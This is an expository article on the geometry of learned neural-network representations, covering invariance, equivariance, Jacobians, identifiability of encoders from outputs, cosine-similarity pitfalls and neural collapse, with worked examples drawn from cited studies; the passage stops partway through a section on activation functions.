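# Latent space geometry and invariance to irrelevant input changes in learned representations

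## Encoders, representations and invariance

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from an input and uses to produce its output. For example, a network converts the pixels of a bird photograph into a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, which determines the output, such as the word "sparrow". The geometry of a representation consists of the distances, angles and directions among the vectors for different inputs. Much of the research on this geometry concerns invariance, which means that the vector stays the same when the input changes in a way that should not affect the output, such as when the bird sits a little further to the left or the photographer used a different camera.

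Training usually evaluates only a model's outputs, so the intermediate vectors may change a lot when the input changes in irrelevant ways, even if the outputs stay correct. This matters to anyone who wants to use the vectors for something else.

### Encoder and head

Researchers usually describe such a network in two parts. The encoder maps an input to its representation, and the head maps the representation to an output. Together they form the predictor, the whole map from input to output. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, writes it as

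$$f(x) = c(h(x)),$$

with $h$ for the encoder and $c$ for the head. In one experiment there, the encoder is ResNet-18, a standard image network that had already learned from the ImageNet photo collection. The head is a single linear layer, in effect a weighted sum of the encoder's numbers, which decides between "waterbird" and "landbird".

A deep network is a chain of layers, and the encoder can end at any of them. The output vector of the chosen layer is the representation, and the space of such vectors is the latent space. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, examined image networks at several depths and found that invariance builds up from layer to layer, so a claim that a network "is invariant" should specify the layer.

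The split between encoder and head matters in practice because people keep encoders and replace heads. Labelled data are expensive, and Dittadi (2022), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, describes the usual workaround, which is to train one encoder on a large general dataset and then use it as a black box for many later tasks. *The Matching Principle* (2026) notes that if a small, harmless change to the input moves the representation, any head on top of it can respond to that movement, including heads built after the encoder was trained.

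### What people read off distances and directions

Some systems use the latent space with no head at all. A search engine based on dense retrieval turns every document and every query into a vector and returns the documents nearest to the query. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the vector space model that Salton and colleagues formalised in 1975, where the numbers in the vector were weights for individual words. Relevance there is the cosine of the angle between query $q$ and document $d$:

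$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Modern retrievers learn the vectors but still use the same formula. A rewording that changes the direction of the query vector therefore directly affects the ranking, and no later layer corrects for it.

Researchers also use geometry to compare networks, often with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two sets of representations match in their pattern of similarities between examples. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) use it to compare a layer's vectors for images with its vectors for rotated copies. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent, mostly look for directions. Their working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis,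 is that a concept corresponds to an approximately straight direction in a language model's internal vectors. If so, a probe (a small classifier trained on frozen representations) can detect the concept, and adding a vector along that direction can steer the output. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that models pack many features into overlapping subspaces, so a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples may also carry features that happened to occur with the concept in those examples.

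How much the geometry of a latent space means depends on which changes of coordinates one regards as harmless, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues at length. Rotating the whole space preserves distances and angles, while enlarging it uniformly preserves only angles. An invertible linear map that stretches one axis more than another generally preserves neither, but a linear probe can still give the same outputs if its weights are adjusted. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart. Stretching the first axis tenfold turns them into (10, 0) and (10, 1), which are less than 6 degrees apart. Dividing a linear head's first weight by ten restores its original outputs, but a search by cosine similarity now ranks the two vectors as near-duplicates.

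### Invariance and equivariance

Suppose the bird moves twenty pixels to the right. A classifier should still give the same species. If the representation also stays the same, it is invariant to the shift. If it changes, but in a fixed and predictable way, it is equivariant. Lenc and Vedaldi define equivariance to an image transformation $g$ as the existence of a map $M_g$ such that, for every image $x$,

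$$\phi(gx) \approx M_g\,\phi(x),$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder. Invariance is the special case in which $M_g$ does nothing. The bare existence of $M_g$ is a weak condition, since with an encoder that loses no information one can always decode the vector, transform the image and encode it again. So Lenc and Vedaldi also want $M_g$ to be simple, ideally linear, and they require the same $M_g$ to work for every image.

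Convolutional networks show both equivariance and invariance. Their layers are equivariant because they apply the same small filters at every position, so shifting the bird shifts the grid of features by a corresponding amount, apart from border and sampling effects. Averaging the grid over all positions then removes the shift, which makes the result invariant. *SEIS* (2026) reports that convolutional encoders progress from equivariance to invariance with depth. It also reports that data augmentation (training on altered copies of the inputs) strengthened both properties at once, so a network need not give up one to gain the other.

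The rule $M_g$ may look different from the change to the input. Schlesinger and colleagues give the example of a Sobel filter, which responds to changes in brightness along one axis of an image. Rotating the image by 180 degrees rotates the filter's output and also flips its sign. Someone who expected only the rotation would measure a large error, even though the output changes in a perfectly regular way.

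A text example is a question that asks which animal is a mammal and offers (A) trout and (B) otter. If the two animals swap places, the model should still pick the otter (invariance), so the letter in its answer should change from B to A (equivariance). *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) classifies option order and letters as non-semantic factors that in principle should not influence the choice.

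*Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small and now old model that takes images and text, on 191 multiple-choice questions about pictures. Removing the letters that labelled the options made the model's answers more consistent, but they still depended on the order of the options. In one case, moving only the incorrect options changed the answer from "Mickey Mouse", which was correct, to "Bugs Bunny".

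### The Jacobian

The Jacobian measures how sensitive a representation is to small changes in the input, where sensitivity is the opposite of invariance. It is a matrix with a row for each coordinate of the representation and a column for each coordinate of the input. Each entry is a partial derivative, the rate at which one representation coordinate changes when one input coordinate changes slightly and the other input coordinates stay fixed.

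Imagine an encoder with two inputs, the length of a bird's beak $x_1$ and the brightness of the background $x_2$, and a representation with two coordinates:

$$z_1 = 2x_1, \qquad z_2 = x_1 + x_2^2.$$

Its Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 2x_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{which at } x_2 = 1.5 \text{ is } \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column gives the response to the beak and the second gives the response to the background. If the brightness increases by 0.1, the move predicted by the matrix is (0, 0.3). The true move is (0, 0.31), because the Jacobian is exact only in the limit of very small changes. If the beak lengthens by 0.1, the representation moves by (0.2, 0.1), a distance of about 0.22. So for this picture, a change in brightness moves the representation further than an equal change in beak length. For a picture with $x_2 = 0$, the second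 column is all zeros, so the encoder is locally invariant to brightness.

If a head that reads only $z_1$ is added, the predictor is completely invariant to brightness for every picture, but the representation still is not. Testing the predictor's answers would not reveal that the representation depends on brightness, but searching by distance in this latent space or attaching a new head that reads $z_2$ would.

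### Irrelevant to which task?

A nuisance factor is a property of the input that should not affect the answer to a given task. Dittadi points out that nuisance factors are often features of the data that don't matter for one task but may matter for another. For example, the background of a bird photo is a nuisance factor when the task is to name the bird, but it is the signal when the task is to name the habitat.

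*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) presents a method that makes CLIP, a widely used model of images and text, invariant to most background variation. This suits Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds regardless of background. But performance collapsed on Places365, where the task is to recognise the scene itself.

A single background can contain both misleading detail and useful information. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) considers photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The fine detail of the scenery is specific to each camera and misleading at others, but the type of habitat is a fairly good clue to the species anywhere. The paper's method cuts out the animal and pastes it onto other backgrounds, using only those from cameras that also recorded the same species. This randomizes the detail while roughly preserving the habitat.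 Similarly, in birdsong recordings, microphone settings are a nuisance, while the characteristic noise of a habitat is a clue to the species.

One encoder is therefore unlikely to have the right invariances for every task. *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2021) compared encoders that had learned invariance mainly to spatial changes with encoders that had learned it mainly to changes of appearance, such as colour. The spatially invariant encoders did well at classification. Those invariant to appearance did better on pose tasks, as one would expect, since an encoder that discards position loses much of the information about pose. Dittadi describes the trade-off in terms of information. A representation is sufficient for a task if it keeps everything in the input that bears on the answer, and minimal if it is sufficient and keeps as little else as possible. A minimal representation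 is invariant to nuisance factors, so it may be insufficient for another task that depends on them.

### Two ways to get it wrong

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways a model can fail. The first was already well known from adversarial examples, where a change to the pixels too slight to matter changes the model's answer. The paper shows that deep networks also fail in the opposite way, giving the same response when the input changes in ways that matter to the task.

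Search engines provide everyday examples of the second failure. Encoders that reduce a sentence to a single vector tend to place "the dog bit the man" close to "the man bit the dog", which shares all its words. They also tend to place a sentence close to the same sentence with a "not" inserted. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by training four encoders with such near-misses as examples of sentences that do not match. Separation improved for negation and spatial reversals, but less clearly for swapped roles. Average ranking quality on retrieval tasks outside the training data fell by 8 to 9 percent for three of the encoders and by 40 percent for the fourth. *NONSENSE* (2026) examines an extreme version of the failure, in which a text with no coherent meaning might be among a query's nearest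 neighbours.

Invariance is therefore nothing to maximise. An encoder that assigns the same vector to every input is invariant to everything, and useless.

### Where the aim came from

Research on invariance predates deep learning. In *Tangent Prop* (1991), Simard, Victorri and colleagues worked on recognising handwritten digits, where a slight rotation or shift should not change the answer. They judged that learning this from data alone was often infeasible, so they trained the network to make the derivative of its output zero along distortions they chose. In a small test on a function with flat stretches, the network reached stable performance after 1,300 passes through the training data, compared with 8,000 when they added distorted copies to the data instead.

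Their constraint applied to the output. Twenty years later, Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, applied it to the representation instead, by penalising the squared entries of the encoder's Jacobian. Their networks were autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing their own input. Only the encoder was used afterwards, so the reconstruction did not need to be stable. Rifai and colleagues also saw that the penalty alone would favour a constant representation, but the need to reconstruct the input counteracted this.

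Designers can also build a symmetry into the architecture, so that the network obeys it exactly. Schlesinger and colleagues cite recent work in which ordinary networks, trained on many transformed inputs, outperform such designs with the same amount of computation. Whether these ordinary networks respect the symmetry depends on training and is not guaranteed. Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, argues that ordinary training does not ensure invariance, because the task loss does not penalize how far the representation moves when the input changes. For example, a chest X-ray classifier trained on scans whose scanner artefacts correlated with the diagnosis could remain sensitive to scanner noise unrelated to disease. Rajput offers this example as a hypothesis, and the accompanying proof covers a simple linear model, so it remains an open question whether training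 for the answer alone produces the right invariances.

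## What a task loss fixes about a representation and what it leaves free

A task loss depends only on a model's outputs, so two encoders have the same loss whenever they form the same predictor when combined with their heads. Such encoders can still differ a great deal. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (s, n) and the correct label is the sign of s, so that n is a nuisance factor. Encoder 1 outputs s and drops n. Encoder 2 outputs (s, 10n), and its head gives the second coordinate zero weight. Both predictors return the sign of s for every input, so their outputs can't reveal which encoder was used.

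The inputs A = (1, 0), B = (1, 1) and C = (−1, 0) show the difference in geometry. A and B share a label and differ only in n, while C has the other label.

| Distance | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A to B (same label, different n) | 0 | 10 |
| A to C (different label, same n) | 2 | 2 |

The nearest neighbour of A is B under encoder 1 but C under encoder 2. A search by distance with encoder 2 would therefore return an example of the wrong class, even though the classifier makes no mistakes on the same vectors. Cosine similarity has the same problem. Encoder 2 maps B to (1, 10), whose cosine with A is only 0.10. B's vector has a cosine of 0.98 with the vector for the input (−1, 1), which has the other label and the same n. Replacing the factor of 10 with 1,000 would not change the loss.

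### Which properties follow from the predictor

Sevetlidis gives a criterion for the general case. Within a class of encoder-head pairs, such as all the networks a given architecture allows, the pairs that compute the same predictor form a group that Sevetlidis calls a fiber. The predictor determines a property of the representation exactly when, within each fiber, the property is the same for every pair. If the property differs between two pairs in a fiber, no amount of observing their predictor's behaviour can determine it.

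Stated like this, the criterion is close to a definition. Its practical use is that a single counterexample settles the matter, and Sevetlidis provides a recipe for producing one. Start from any encoder $h$ and head $c$, pick any further quantity $q(x)$ that one can compute from the input, and define

$$h^q(x) = (h(x),\, q(x)), \qquad c^q(u, v) = c(u).$$

The new encoder appends $q$ to the old representation, and the new head uses only the old part. So $c^q(h^q(x)) = c(h(x))$ for every input, and the two models have the same loss, accuracy and confidence. Suppose $h$ was invariant to moving the bird sideways in the picture, and let $q(x)$ be the bird's horizontal position. Then the new representation changes whenever the bird moves sideways. So in any class that contains both models, the predictor doesn't determine whether the representation is invariant. The same construction shows that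 the predictor doesn't determine whether a representation is compact, or whether it contains information about the camera. Encoder 2 in the toy example is encoder 1 with $q = 10n$ appended.

If every head in the class of heads is injective, meaning that it never maps two different representations to the same output, then a change to the input preserves the representation exactly when it preserves the output, so testing the outputs is enough. Without that restriction, a changed output still proves that the representation changed, but an unchanged output doesn't prove that the representation stayed the same. The task loss therefore requires an encoder to separate inputs that need different outputs, though not by any particular distance, since a linear head's weights can make up for any rescaling of the vectors.

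Sevetlidis also applied the recipe to trained networks. One, a ResNet-18 trained on the celebrity portraits in CelebA, detected smiling with 93 percent accuracy. Appending any one of 39 other attributes necessarily left every prediction unchanged and let a probe read that attribute perfectly. The measurements on the original encoder are more informative. They use the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.97 for eyeglasses and 0.98 for baldness, although neither is obviously related to smiling, and 0.68 for "big lips". A probe on an object classifier trained on PACS, a dataset with four styles of picture, identified the style correctly 95 percent of the time. Both encoders started from ImageNet weights, so they may have encoded some of this information before they were trained on these tasks.

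### Waterbirds classifiers with matched accuracy

Appending a coordinate by hand shows what is possible, but not how much representations differ among models that people actually train. To test this, Sevetlidis trained ResNet-18 classifiers on Waterbirds with five methods, running each ten times. One method used only the task loss, two used different kinds of bottleneck to limit what the representation can carry, one penalized changes in the representation when the image is altered, and one used a contrastive loss that draws images of the same class together. For each run of the other four methods, Sevetlidis kept the settings whose validation accuracy and loss were closest to those of the matching task-only run.

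| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Background probe (%) | Movement under image changes | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-only | 87.7 | 88.7 | 0.387 | 35.7 |
| Deterministic bottleneck | 88.3 | 82.1 | 0.278 | 1.9 |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8 | 85.5 | 0.444 | 1.8 |
| Penalty on movement | 89.0 | 89.3 | 0.326 | 20.8 |
| Supervised contrastive | 88.8 | 89.3 | 0.361 | 18.7 |

Effective rank is roughly the number of directions over which the vectors spread out. It was about 36 with task-only training and about two with the bottlenecks, with almost no difference in accuracy. It also varied widely between runs of the same task-only recipe, with a standard deviation of 18.9.

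The background probe classifies backgrounds as water or land from the frozen representation, and guessing would score 50 percent. Squeezing the vectors into about two directions lowered its score by only a few points. Backgrounds in Waterbirds correlate with the label, so keeping information about them can help a model predict it. The variational bottleneck made the background slightly harder to read than task-only training did, but its representations moved more under image changes. The penalty on movement made the background easier to read and reduced movement. These differences in movement are small compared with the variation between runs.

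The models in this study must give different answers on some photographs, because their accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background ranged from 54.5 percent for the variational bottleneck to 63.1 percent for the movement penalty. The study is therefore not an instance of the recipe above, but it supports the more practical point that we can infer little about a representation from accuracy and average loss, the numbers people usually report.

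### When the outputs do determine the final representation

The outputs of a bird classifier with two labels contain little information. A language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and the theory for such models reaches a conclusion that at first looks like the opposite of Sevetlidis's. It covers models whose last step is

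$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(h(x) \cdot w_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(h(x) \cdot w_{y'})},$$

where $h(x)$ is the final representation, with $m$ coordinates, and $w_y$ is a vector that the head stores for label $y$. Many image classifiers have this form too. Several groups proved versions of the result between 2020 and 2023, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, give a unified proof.

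The result, called linear identifiability, needs a diversity condition. For a reference label 0 and a reference input $x_0$, the differences $w_y - w_0$ must span all $m$ dimensions, and so must the differences $h(x) - h(x_0)$. This means that the head uses every direction in the latent space and the representations of the inputs vary in every direction. The condition requires at least $m + 1$ labels. GPT-2, an early language model, can easily meet it because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer coordinates in its representation.

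Now suppose that two models with representations of the same size give identical probabilities for every input and every label, and that one of them meets the condition. Then their final representations are related by an invertible linear map. The proof is short. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between two labels' probabilities cancels the denominator:

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(0 \mid x)} = h(x) \cdot (w_y - w_0).$$

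The second model, $(h', w')$, has the same probabilities, so $h(x) \cdot (w_y - w_0) = h'(x) \cdot (w'_y - w'_0)$ for every $x$ and $y$. Choose $m$ labels whose differences in the first model are linearly independent and make those differences the columns of a matrix $L$. Build $L'$ from the same labels in the second model. Then $L^\top h(x) = L'^\top h'(x)$, and since $L$ is invertible,

$$h(x) = T\,h'(x), \qquad T = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top.$$

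Because the vectors $h(x)$ vary in all $m$ directions, $T$ must be invertible as well. The two networks can have different architectures and numbers of layers.

This is compatible with Sevetlidis's criterion, because the diversity condition fails when the head gives a coordinate zero weight for every label. In the toy example, the head of encoder 2 does this to the second coordinate. The difference between the label vectors then lies along the first axis and cannot span the plane, so the theorem doesn't apply. No choice of weights would let the Waterbirds classifiers meet the condition, because two labels give only one difference vector and a ResNet-18 representation has 512 coordinates. The outputs determine the representation along one direction and leave the other 511 undetermined. In Sevetlidis's terms, diversity narrows the class of allowed models until the remaining pairs in each group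 agree on more properties.

Exact invariance is one of those properties. Since $L$ is invertible, two inputs with the same probability for every label must have the same final representation. For example, if rewording a question left all of a language model's next-token probabilities unchanged, the final vector would be unchanged too. This is a case of the injective head described above. All 50,000 or so probabilities have to match exactly, so it isn't enough for the most likely token to stay the same.

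### Distances remain free

Identical probabilities still don't determine relative distances, because $T$ can stretch some directions more than others. Suppose the toy example has a third label, and a model has the representation (s, n) and the label vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0.01). The third label's score is 0.01n, so the head now uses n slightly and the diversity condition holds. A second model with the representation (s, 10n) and the label vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0.001) gives the same scores and therefore the same probabilities. But the distance from A to B is 1 in the first model and 10 in the second, while the distance from A to C is 2 in both. A's nearest neighbour again changes from B to C, even though both models now meet every condition of the theorem.

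Invertible linear maps keep equal vectors equal and parallel differences parallel, but they can change how lengths in different directions compare. For example, the model's output probabilities, even for every possible input, don't determine whether changing the camera moves the representation further than changing the species does.

Kornblith and colleagues have argued that a measure of similarity between networks should ignore rotations and reflections but not stretching, partly because the relative scale of different activations matters for the task and partly because of how gradient descent behaves. The second reason concerns which of the available representations training tends to produce, which is a separate question from what the loss determines.

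The theorem also covers only the last representation before the probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of earlier layers as an open problem. In general the outputs cannot determine those layers, because Sevetlidis's recipe also works when all the later layers are treated as the head. A middle layer can encode the bird's position in coordinates that the next layer discards. The final representation and all the probabilities would then be the same as in a network that never computed the position. This matters in practice because people often take vectors from a middle layer.

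### Rescaling and cosine similarity

A simple kind of stretching already causes trouble in recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Many of them learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two vectors. Afterwards people often compare items with each other by cosine similarity. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that this can give arbitrary results. One common training objective is

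$$\|X - XPQ^\top\|^2 + \lambda\,\|PQ^\top\|^2,$$

where $X$ is a table of which users consumed which items, the rows of $Q$ are the item vectors, and the rows of $XP$ are the user vectors. The second term discourages large values and $\lambda$ sets its strength. $P$ and $Q$ appear only as the product $PQ^\top$. One can therefore multiply each column of $P$ by any nonzero number and divide the matching column of $Q$ by the same number, and neither the predictions nor the objective will change. The cosines between items do change. When the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one choice of these numbers makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero, so that every item is similar only to itself. Another choice gives very different similarities from what is, as far as its predictions go, the same model.

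Whether the cosines are arbitrary depends on the objective. If it penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately, the solution is unique up to rotation, and rotation preserves cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those unique cosines are good measures of similarity. They also cite earlier experiments in which the objective that leaves cosines arbitrary predicted held-out data better, so practitioners may well choose it. To illustrate the arbitrariness, they simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups and trained vectors with 50 coordinates. Three moderate rescalings of one solution produced visibly different patterns of similarity between the items. Their proofs cover only linear models. They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may be subject to different penalties, but they did not test this.

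Bouhsine (2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*) accepts the result but blames the training objective. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, the coordinates generally can't be rescaled, because that would change the lengths. CLIP and many sentence encoders already normalise their vectors during training. Normalising only after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected the vectors' directions.

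Bouhsine's proof that the constraint removes every rescaling has a gap. For example, the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and cosine 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but now have cosine 0.5. No such rescaling exists when a collection contains many vectors in varied directions, so the conclusion holds for realistic collections. The constraint only stops cosines from depending on an arbitrary choice of scaling, and they can still change with a nuisance factor.

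### Nearly identical outputs

Linear identifiability assumes that two models give exactly the same probabilities, which separately trained networks never do. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that nearly equal probabilities do not imply nearly linearly related representations. The usual measure of how close the probabilities are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra log-loss from using one model's probabilities when the other's are correct. It is a natural choice because cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers and language models, equals the KL divergence from the true probabilities plus a constant. For any positive number, there are two models whose KL divergence is below it and whose representations are not related by any linear map.

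Their construction permutes the labels, as in this example with four labels and two coordinates. In the first model, the label vectors have length 10 and lie on a circle, with "cat" at the top, "dog" on the right, "ship" at the bottom and "truck" on the left. The representation of each picture has length 1 and points towards its label. A cat picture then scores 10 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and "truck", and −10 for "ship", which gives "cat" a probability of 0.9999. In the second model, "dog" and "ship" swap places, and the representations of dog and ship pictures move with them. A cat picture now scores 0 for "ship" and −10 for "dog", but the probability of "cat" is still 0.9999.

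The two models differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.0001, and their KL divergence is about 0.0005. But cats are closer to dogs than to ships in the first model, and closer to ships than to dogs in the second. No linear map takes the first arrangement to the second, because it would have to keep the cats at (0, 1) and so would also fix (0, −1), where the ships were before they moved.

Lengthening the label vectors pushes the probabilities closer to 0 and 1 without changing the representations. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18 in a numerical test, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. This correlation is 1 when one set of vectors is a linear transformation of the other, and close to 0 when they have no linear relation. So two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero training loss and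 still have very different representations.

The same effect makes the result about exact invariance fragile. Suppose the label vectors in the four-label model have length 50. A small change to a cat picture could move its representation from 30 degrees on one side of the "cat" direction to 30 degrees on the other, and the probability of "cat" would stay above 0.9999999 throughout. The representation would have moved a distance of 1, compared with about 1.4 between the centres of the cat and dog clusters. The probabilities do change, as the theorem requires, but far too little to notice in practice.

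Something like the permutation also occurs in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 ten times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a two-dimensional representation so that they could plot it. Cars were next to trucks and cats next to dogs in all ten runs. Aeroplanes were next to birds in five runs, and in four others frogs lay between them. Two of the runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. This supports the claim that similar performance doesn't imply similar representations. However, the KL divergence between those two models was about 1.1, which is not small, so the result doesn't show the theorem's more surprising case.

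*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small logit distance does guarantee that two models' representations are close to linearly related. The logit distance is the typical difference between the two models' logits, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. The guarantee holds because an unlikely label's logit counts as much as a likely one's. The KL divergence can bound the logit distance only if no probability falls below some minimum $\tau$, and then the squared distance is at most $4(\log \tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. If the smallest probability is one in a million, that factor is about 760 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would then guarantee only that the squared distance is below about 760,000, far above the largest value possible for two such models with ten labels.

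This affects distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, usually by minimising the KL divergence. On a synthetic task, students trained this way matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9 percent, but their representations had a mean canonical correlation of 0.58 with the teacher's, compared with 0.999 for students trained on the logit distance. The effect was more serious on SUB, a set of generated bird images with 33 classes and 33 annotated attributes such as crest colour. The teacher had learned both the classes and the attributes. The KL students predicted the classes well, but a linear probe on their representations identified the attribute only slightly better than chance. For one type of logit-trained student, the probe came within 17 percentage points of the teacher, but class accuracy was somewhat lower.

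Part of the gap in these experiments may come from how hard each loss is to optimise, rather than from a weakness of the KL divergence itself. On both datasets, the students trained on logits ended up closer to the teacher even in KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it.

How much the loss leaves free also depends on the network. In the 2025 work, Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane, with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units and 20 random starts per width, and kept the networks with more than 90 percent accuracy. Wider networks learned more similar representations from one run to the next. Their output distributions were also closer, by a measure that gives weight to unlikely labels. Every width used the same loss, so the extra agreement must come from the network and the way it trains.

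## Which representations training actually produces

Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps that lower the loss. It reaches only some of the representations that the loss permits. For example, an encoder that outputs (s, 10n) can have a perfect loss, but nothing obvious in gradient descent would amplify a coordinate that the head doesn't use. Experiments show that training shifts a network's sensitivity towards the properties that matter for the task, and that the similarities between inputs partly match across large models. But irrelevant properties often remain readable, distances can depend on the random starting weights, and some networks compute a simple, symmetrical output in a surprisingly disorderly way.

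### Sensitivity concentrates on relevant factors

In *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, Krishnagopal (2026) trained small networks on inputs of eight random numbers. The signs of the first two determined which of four classes an input belonged to, so the other six were nuisance factors.

Krishnagopal measures sensitivity with the covariance matrix of the hidden units, which records how much each unit varies across a set of examples and which units vary together. Dividing the matrix by its trace removes the overall scale:

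$$\rho = \frac{H_c^\top H_c}{\operatorname{Tr}(H_c^\top H_c)},$$

where each row of $H_c$ is one example's hidden vector minus the average vector. The next step is to change one of the eight input numbers by a tiny percentage in every example and calculate how quickly $\rho$ changes. The quantum Fisher information, a formula from physics that works equally well for ordinary networks, gives this rate.

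Before training, the two relevant numbers accounted for 22 percent of the total sensitivity, close to the 25 percent expected if all eight counted equally. After training, their share was 63 percent in the first hidden layer and 93 percent in the second, so it increased with depth. A simpler measure based on the Jacobian gave 84 percent for the second layer.

Another experiment used dSprites, a set of computer-drawn shapes whose size, rotation and position are known exactly. Krishnagopal trained separate networks with the same architecture to predict size, horizontal position or vertical position. The factor each network predicted accounted for 100, 72 and 73 percent of its sensitivity respectively, after adjusting for how much each factor changes the pixels. Changing only the prediction target therefore reorganised the representation, which rules out the explanation that sensitivity follows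 whatever varies most in the pictures.

In the networks that predicted position, irrelevant factors still accounted for over a quarter of the sensitivity. Both measures subtract the average response, so they would not detect a nuisance factor that shifted every representation by the same amount in the same direction. These networks were also very small by current standards.

In an earlier study, *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks to report the shape, texture or colour of an object, with the three properties varying independently. Before training, probes could already decode all three from the upper layers. Training made the target property easier to decode and the other two harder, but probes could still decode those two above chance. This is compatible with Krishnagopal's result, because a probe can detect a difference that is small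 but consistent.

A property's relevance to the label didn't fully determine whether the networks learned it. When two properties predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. This order matched how easily probes could read the properties before training. Sometimes an easy but unreliable property suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better. Hermann and Lampinen also found that a trained network's representations resembled those of an untrained network more than those of a network trained on a different task.

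### Neural collapse

The final layer of a classifier can undergo neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020. *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) describes this as a phenomenon, often observed after prolonged training, in which the final representation keeps only the label information.

In full collapse, all training examples of a class have the same vector. The class vectors, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and are as far apart in angle as possible. The head's label vectors point in the same directions as the class vectors, so choosing a label means finding the nearest class vector.

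A simplified model explains why training would favor this arrangement. In this model, training can move each final vector freely, and the loss is cross-entropy plus a small penalty on the vector's squared length. For a fixed head, cross-entropy is convex in the representation. Replacing all the vectors of a class with their mean therefore cannot increase the average cross-entropy, and it reduces the length penalty unless the vectors were already equal. So at the minimum, each class occupies a single point.

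The angles follow from a short calculation. If $C$ class vectors have length 1, the squared length of their sum is

$$C + \sum_{i \neq j} \cos\theta_{ij} \geq 0.$$

There are $C(C-1)$ cosines in the sum, so their average is at least $-1/(C-1)$. With classes of equal size, the loss is lowest when every cosine equals this bound. The angle between classes is then 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.

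Full collapse would make the final representation invariant to every nuisance factor that varies within a class of training examples. Two training photographs of sparrows would have the same vector even if they came from different cameras. Collapse would also erase information about which classes are similar, since cats would be exactly as far from dogs as from ships.

But collapse describes only the final layer, and mainly on the training examples. The simplified model also ignores how a network computes its vectors. Alleman and colleagues point out that training adjusts weights, and that the inputs and architecture limit how those weights can rearrange the vectors. Ordinary training can stop far short of collapse. With two classes, collapse would leave the vectors varying along a single direction, but the vectors of Sevetlidis's task-only Waterbirds classifiers spread over many directions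 and still contained information about the background.

### How the task and the activation function shape hidden layers

Alleman and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer to see what happens before the final layer. Each hidden unit applies an activation function to a weighted sum of the inputs. They compared two common activation functions, tanh and ReLU. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, while ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

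The inputs came from four clusters, two with label 0 and two with label 1. Tanh and ReLU networks both learned the task, but the hidden layers of the tanh networks mostly kept the distinction between the labels, while those of the ReLU networks kept more of the arrangement of the four clusters. Alleman and colleagues also tested whether a probe could separate the clusters in ways the task did not require. This became harder during training in tanh networks and easier in ReLU networks.

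The update rule for a hidden unit's input weights $w$ shows why:

$$\Delta w = \sum_i \epsilon_i\, f'(w \cdot x_i)\, x_i,$$

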